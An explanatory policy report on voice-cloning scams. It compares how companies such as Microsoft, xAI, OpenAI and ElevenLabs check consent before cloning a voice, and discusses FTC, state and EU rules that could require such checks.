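A successful clone shows that a safeguard was missing or weak on the day of the test. A blocked attempt is less conclusive, because another recording or another user may get through. For instance, ElevenLabs' no-go list stopped the Center for Countering Digital Hate from cloning Biden's voice, but did not stop reporters at 404 Media. Neither kind of result shows how many criminals use the product, or how many give up when they meet a check.

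Official statistics do not count voice-cloning scams separately. Americans reported more than 845,000 impostor scams in 2024, but the FTC has no specific figures for voice cloning, according to Axios. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) notes that the FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million in 2025, but that sum covers more than cloned voices. In a 2023 McAfee survey of 7,000 people, cited by IT Brew, a quarter said that they or someone they knew had experienced a voice-cloning scam, though few of them could have known for certain that software produced the voice.

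Victims' stories have the same drawback. One Consumer Reports member had worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years and was still deceived by a caller who sounded like a nephew. Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs describes a New York man sentenced to prison for helping to take about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, some of whom believed that AI had imitated their relatives. Neither account identifies a voice-cloning product. Family-emergency scams are also older than voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may accept a poor imitation.

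The companies could supply better numbers. Hassan asked ElevenLabs for several that are missing from its safety page: how many users it had caught trying to clone voices without consent, how many of those attempts it detected before a clone existed, and what percentage of attempts to clone no-go voices it stops in real time.

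## Can consent be verified, and should companies be made to verify it?

A cloning company can only infer from a ticked box, a recording or a document that the person whose voice it will copy has agreed. The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The customer claimed to have permission | Whether the claim is true |
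| Live-recording check | Sound reached a microphone during the session | Whether a person was speaking, and whether they agreed to cloning |
| Consent statement | Somebody, or some software, produced the required words | Whether the voice is the one in the reference sample |
| Consent statement with speaker matching | The voices in the two recordings are alike | Whether the statement is real speech, and who the speaker is |
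| Identity documents or human review | A named person stands behind the request, and a reviewer found the evidence plausible | Whether the evidence is genuine, and whether that person owns the voice |

Self-attestation gives a company grounds to close an account if the user's claim was false, but the company learns nothing about the speaker from it.

### Two current procedures

Microsoft combines a consent statement with speaker matching for its "personal voice" feature. Speakers give their first and last names and name the company that will use the voice. The customer enters both names separately, and they must match the recording. This improves on OpenAI's procedure, in which the statement does not identify the customer. But Microsoft's speakers say only that they are "aware" of the plan to create and use a synthetic version of their voice, which is slightly weaker than agreeing to it,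 and the statement sets no limit on what the voice may say. Customers can upload a prerecorded statement, so there is no check that it was recorded live either.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, describes a stricter procedure. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, the user reads a verification phrase aloud while software transcribes it and compares it with the expected words. The system then computes speaker embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise how a voice sounds) for the phrase and for the longer recording, and checks that they belong to the same person. xAI concludes that "you can't clone someone else's voice", which is more than these steps can establish. The phrase it uses as an illustration, "My voice is my key", doesn't mention cloning, so somebody could read it without knowing what it was for.

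xAI's pages are also inconsistent. The announcement rules out cloning from an existing recording, but xAI's *Clone your voice* invites users to upload one or record in the browser. Perhaps only the phrase has to be live. For enterprise customers whose own software creates the voices, xAI's *Custom Voices* documentation of October 2026 lists an audio file as the only required item and describes no phrase at all. xAI may deal with consent in those customers' contracts.

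The same documentation limits the feature to the United States, excluding Illinois, and gives no reason. Illinois has a strict law on collecting biometric data, including voiceprints, which may explain the exclusion. If so, the law may also discourage speaker matching, since a company has to analyse a voice to check whose it is.

Human reviewers can do things that software can't, such as reading a contract or telephoning the speaker. But they shouldn't judge by ear whether a voice is cloned. Senator Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites research from 2025 by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, who found people "poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones".

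### Forged consent statements

In Hugging Face's proposed consent gate, a language model writes a new consent statement for each request, so an old recording is even less likely to contain the words. The statement names the cloning model and includes a sentence on a random everyday topic, such as the weather or coffee. The speaker has to read it directly into a microphone. But Hugging Face concedes that somebody could produce the statement with another speech generator.

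This makes one company's check depend on other companies' checks. An impostor who gets a clone from a service that asks users only to tick a box can use it to forge the consent statement a stricter service requires. Veed's co-founder thought this unrealistic, since the impostor would already have a clone. But services differ in quality, languages and support for live conversation, so the impostor may still want a second one.

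Speaker matching is a weak defence against forgery because a good clone sounds like the person it copies. Hassan's letter cites BBC and Vice reports of cloned voices getting past banks' voice identification, which relies on the same kind of comparison. In 2024 OpenAI advised banks to abandon voice identification, yet it now uses speaker matching to check consent. Live recording has a similar weakness because voices can be cloned in real time. The letter also cites NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, which found in September 2025 that people with limited money and technical skill could obtain the tools to do this.

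Hugging Face suggests checking where the consent audio came from. With the watermark check that ElevenLabs released for other firms' software in November 2026, a competitor could refuse any consent statement that carried the ElevenLabs watermark. For speech without a watermark, a company would need a detector that estimates whether the audio is synthetic.

Microsoft and xAI give no error rates in their descriptions of speaker matching, so the following example uses invented rates to show which errors matter most.

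Suppose a company receives 100,000 cloning requests, of which 1,000 are unauthorised. Its speaker matching wrongly rejects 3% of honest users and passes 2% of speakers whose voices don't match. It therefore refuses 2,970 of the 99,000 honest users and lets 20 impostors through. Now suppose 300 of the impostors forge the statement and 90% of them succeed. Then 270 of the forgers pass, along with 2% of the other 700 impostors, or 14, for a total of 284.

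The company could then add a detector. Suppose it catches 80% of the forgeries that passed matching and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users who passed.

| Hypothetical procedure | Unauthorised clones made | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation, if every impostor ticks the box | 1,000 | 0 |
| Speaker matching, no forgeries | 20 | 2,970 |
| Speaker matching, 300 forgeries | 284 | 2,970 |
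| Speaker matching and a detector, 300 forgeries | 68 | 3,930 |

Even with forgeries, speaker matching stops 716 of the 1,000 impostors, so it is far better than a tick-box. Forgeries account for 270 of the 284 who get through, so halving the rate at which the matching passes mismatched speakers would stop only seven more. A company in this position should spend its money on detecting synthetic speech rather than on more accurate matching.

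A refusal is also poor evidence of fraud. In the example, with 300 forgeries and no detector, about four in five of the people refused are honest. Many of them could try again. If the errors were random, only about 89 of the 2,970 honest users refused would fail twice. In practice, some people would fail every time because of the way they speak.

### Patients, free models and stock voices

Some people cannot pass a spoken check. In OpenAI's Voice Engine pilot, doctors Fatima Mirza, Rohaid Ali and Konstantina Svokos restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a vascular brain tumour. OpenAI reported that their reference sample came from a video made for a school project. That video would have failed a live-recording check, and a consent statement in her present voice might have failed transcription or speaker matching. xAI promotes its product for people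 who have lost the ability to speak, but its announced rules only help those who made a clone before losing it, because afterwards they can't read the phrase aloud and xAI doesn't accept older recordings.

The best answer is to let such people use a different procedure. A patient can agree in writing or through a communication device, and a clinician can confirm who they are. Impostors could claim to be ill, so a reviewer would need evidence from the clinic. This review is practical if companies reserve it for people who fail the automatic check. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 12 working weeks to handle the 2,970 honest users refused in the example. Reviewing all 100,000 requests would take more than eight years.

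Freely downloadable models are a harder problem, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the consent check. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports acknowledged in The Register (Claburn, March 2025) that open-source software complicates matters, but thought it still worthwhile to press American companies to do better. Consumer Reports wrote in its report on the six products, quoted by Biometric Update, that "imperfect safeguards are better than none". In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to the US Senate's Committee on Aging for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) adds that scammers don't have to seek out open-source models or the dark web, because suitable tools are openly advertised.

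Consumer Reports has the stronger argument about pranksters and opportunists, because many of them will not install a model when a website turns them away. Its argument is less persuasive about the global criminal networks in Hassan's letters, which can afford to hire someone to run the software. No one knows how much fraud would move to free models.

Consent checks also don't stop scams that work in any voice. Brookman and Gedye (2024) point out in *Comments of Consumer Reports* that a fraudster needs no particular voice to pose as a bank or government employee. A stock voice from a company's own catalogue will do, even if the actor who recorded it gave full consent. Reported losses to government impersonation rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America, though the figures don't show how many of the callers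 used synthetic speech. Hassan also raised the use of AI voices in romance scams and noted that ElevenLabs advertised hundreds of "flirty" voices. A law that required only consent checks would not address such cases, though screening text and monitoring accounts can help.

### Does existing American law already require checks?

The strongest reason to make companies verify consent is that each company's checks depend on the others'. A company with a strict procedure may lose customers to a rival that only asks them to tick a box, and clones made with the rival's service can then undermine the strict procedure. The people harmed are often not customers of either company, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

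American consumer groups argue that companies already have a duty to verify consent under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In its complaint against Speechify, the Consumer Federation argues that weak consent checks meet all three conditions. It says that cloned voices enable fraud and damage reputations, and that people whose voices are copied can't prevent this because they have no dealings with Speechify. It also says that better checks, such as live confirmation by the voice's owner, are feasible at a reasonable price.

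The second point is very strong. On the third, the Consumer Federation considers only some of the drawbacks of stricter checks, which also turn away honest users and some patients. That is a reason to provide human review, but it hardly justifies having no working check.

Brookman and Gedye point out that the FTC has held companies responsible for failing to guard against other people's wrongdoing since its data-security cases of 2005. This is their answer to a company that might object that the scammer causes the injury. They also cite the FTC's action against Qchex, an online service that issued cheques without properly verifying that customers controlled the bank accounts, and which a court permanently halted in 2009. The parallel with voice cloning is close, since Speechify lets customers use a voice without verifying that they have any right to it.

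The deception argument is weaker. The Consumer Federation argues that a tick-box and a script to read aloud lead reasonable people to believe that Speechify verifies consent, and that this belief affects their willingness to use the product. That may be true of the script, but a customer who ticks a box is making a promise, which doesn't obviously imply that anyone will check it.

Speechify might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Consumer Federation argues that Speechify helps create the audio. A user supplies a short recording and some text, and Speechify's model generates new speech. The complaint relies partly on the Roommates.com case of 2008, in which a federal appeals court denied protection to a housing site that made users state discriminatory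 preferences through its menus. The comparison is imperfect because Speechify doesn't require anyone to impersonate others.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is a better precedent for the complaint. In that case, the same court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned the product's design and not what users published. A claim that Speechify designed its cloning tool without a consent check also concerns the product's design. No court has yet ruled on the Consumer Federation's argument.

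### The stalled FTC rule

A specific rule would spare the FTC from arguing each case from general principles. In March 2024, the agency published a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, along with a proposal to extend it. The proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would also ban impersonating individuals and make suppliers liable if they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. The FTC had considered supplier liability for the original rule but decided, after reading the public comments, that it needed more analysis.

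For cloning companies, the dispute is mainly over what they must know and do. NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, had proposed holding suppliers liable only if they had actual knowledge of the fraud or their products were inherently deceptive. Brookman and Gedye object that a company could then avoid liability by not looking for fraud, and that fraudsters also use many legitimate products, such as money transfers. Another industry group, Voice on the Net, wanted companies to be liable only if they knew of the fraud and failed to act. Brookman and Gedye argue that a company could protect itself under that standard with a line in its terms of service.

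They consider "reason to know" a clear enough standard of knowledge, but say the proposal does not specify how much a company must do once it has reason to know. Every telephone company, for example, knows that scammers make calls. They would require companies to take reasonable measures, up to the point where a measure costs consumers more than it saves them in fraud. In some cases that could mean not offering a product at all. This duty is vague as a general rule but workable for voice cloning, because the company receives the reference sample and generates the speech itself. It would also allow companies to serve patients who cannot read a statement aloud, whom a requirement that every speaker do so would exclude.

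The FTC gave notice of an informal hearing on the proposal in December 2024, but Claburn found no sign of further progress in March 2025. The Consumer Reports petition asked the agency to resume work on the rule and to use Section 5 to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams.

The FTC has since moved away from this approach. Winters' testimony cites the agency's decision in December 2025 to set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, in a case over fake reviews, and to narrow the liability of companies that supply the means for deception. The FTC's 2026 statement on its regulatory plans criticised "overactive rulemaking" under the previous administration and prioritised enforcing existing law. Section 5 remains available in principle, but the Rytr decision suggests that the agency would be reluctant to use it against a toolmaker.

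On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on updating its impersonation rule to cover platforms that promote scams. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (McDermott, 2026) explains that this concerns online platforms whose advertising systems help scams reach consumers. The update could make scam advertisements harder to spread, but it does not address how a company checks consent before cloning a voice.

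### Congress, the states and the European Union

Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed on 16 April 2026. She asked ElevenLabs whether it requires customers to record a voice in real time and, if not, why not, whether the speaker must read a unique script, and how the company ensures that audio submitted for verification is authentic. Other questions covered voices that impersonate bank or government officials, and contracts that assign liability for misuse.

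In Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, ElevenLabs said it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning public figures and both automated and human reviews. Neither of these safeguards verifies an ordinary person's consent. The other three companies did not immediately respond. Axios said that Congress was considering new laws against scams and that letters like Hassan's were a sign of where lawmakers may act. The letters impose no duty on the companies.

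Gedye told Claburn that state regulation might be more likely than further federal action. The Consumer Federation sent its complaint to state attorneys general as well as the FTC, citing Tennessee's ELVIS Act and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington. Pennsylvania's law penalises creating and distributing a "forged digital likeness" without the person's consent. The Consumer Federation applies it to Speechify's own Obama voice and to clones that customers make. The Obama voice is the more straightforward case because Speechify supplied it, whereas for customers' clones a prosecutor would have to show that providing the tool amounts to creating or distributing the forgery.

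Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. This requirement applies after consent would have been checked, so a company could meet it even if its only check were a tick-box.
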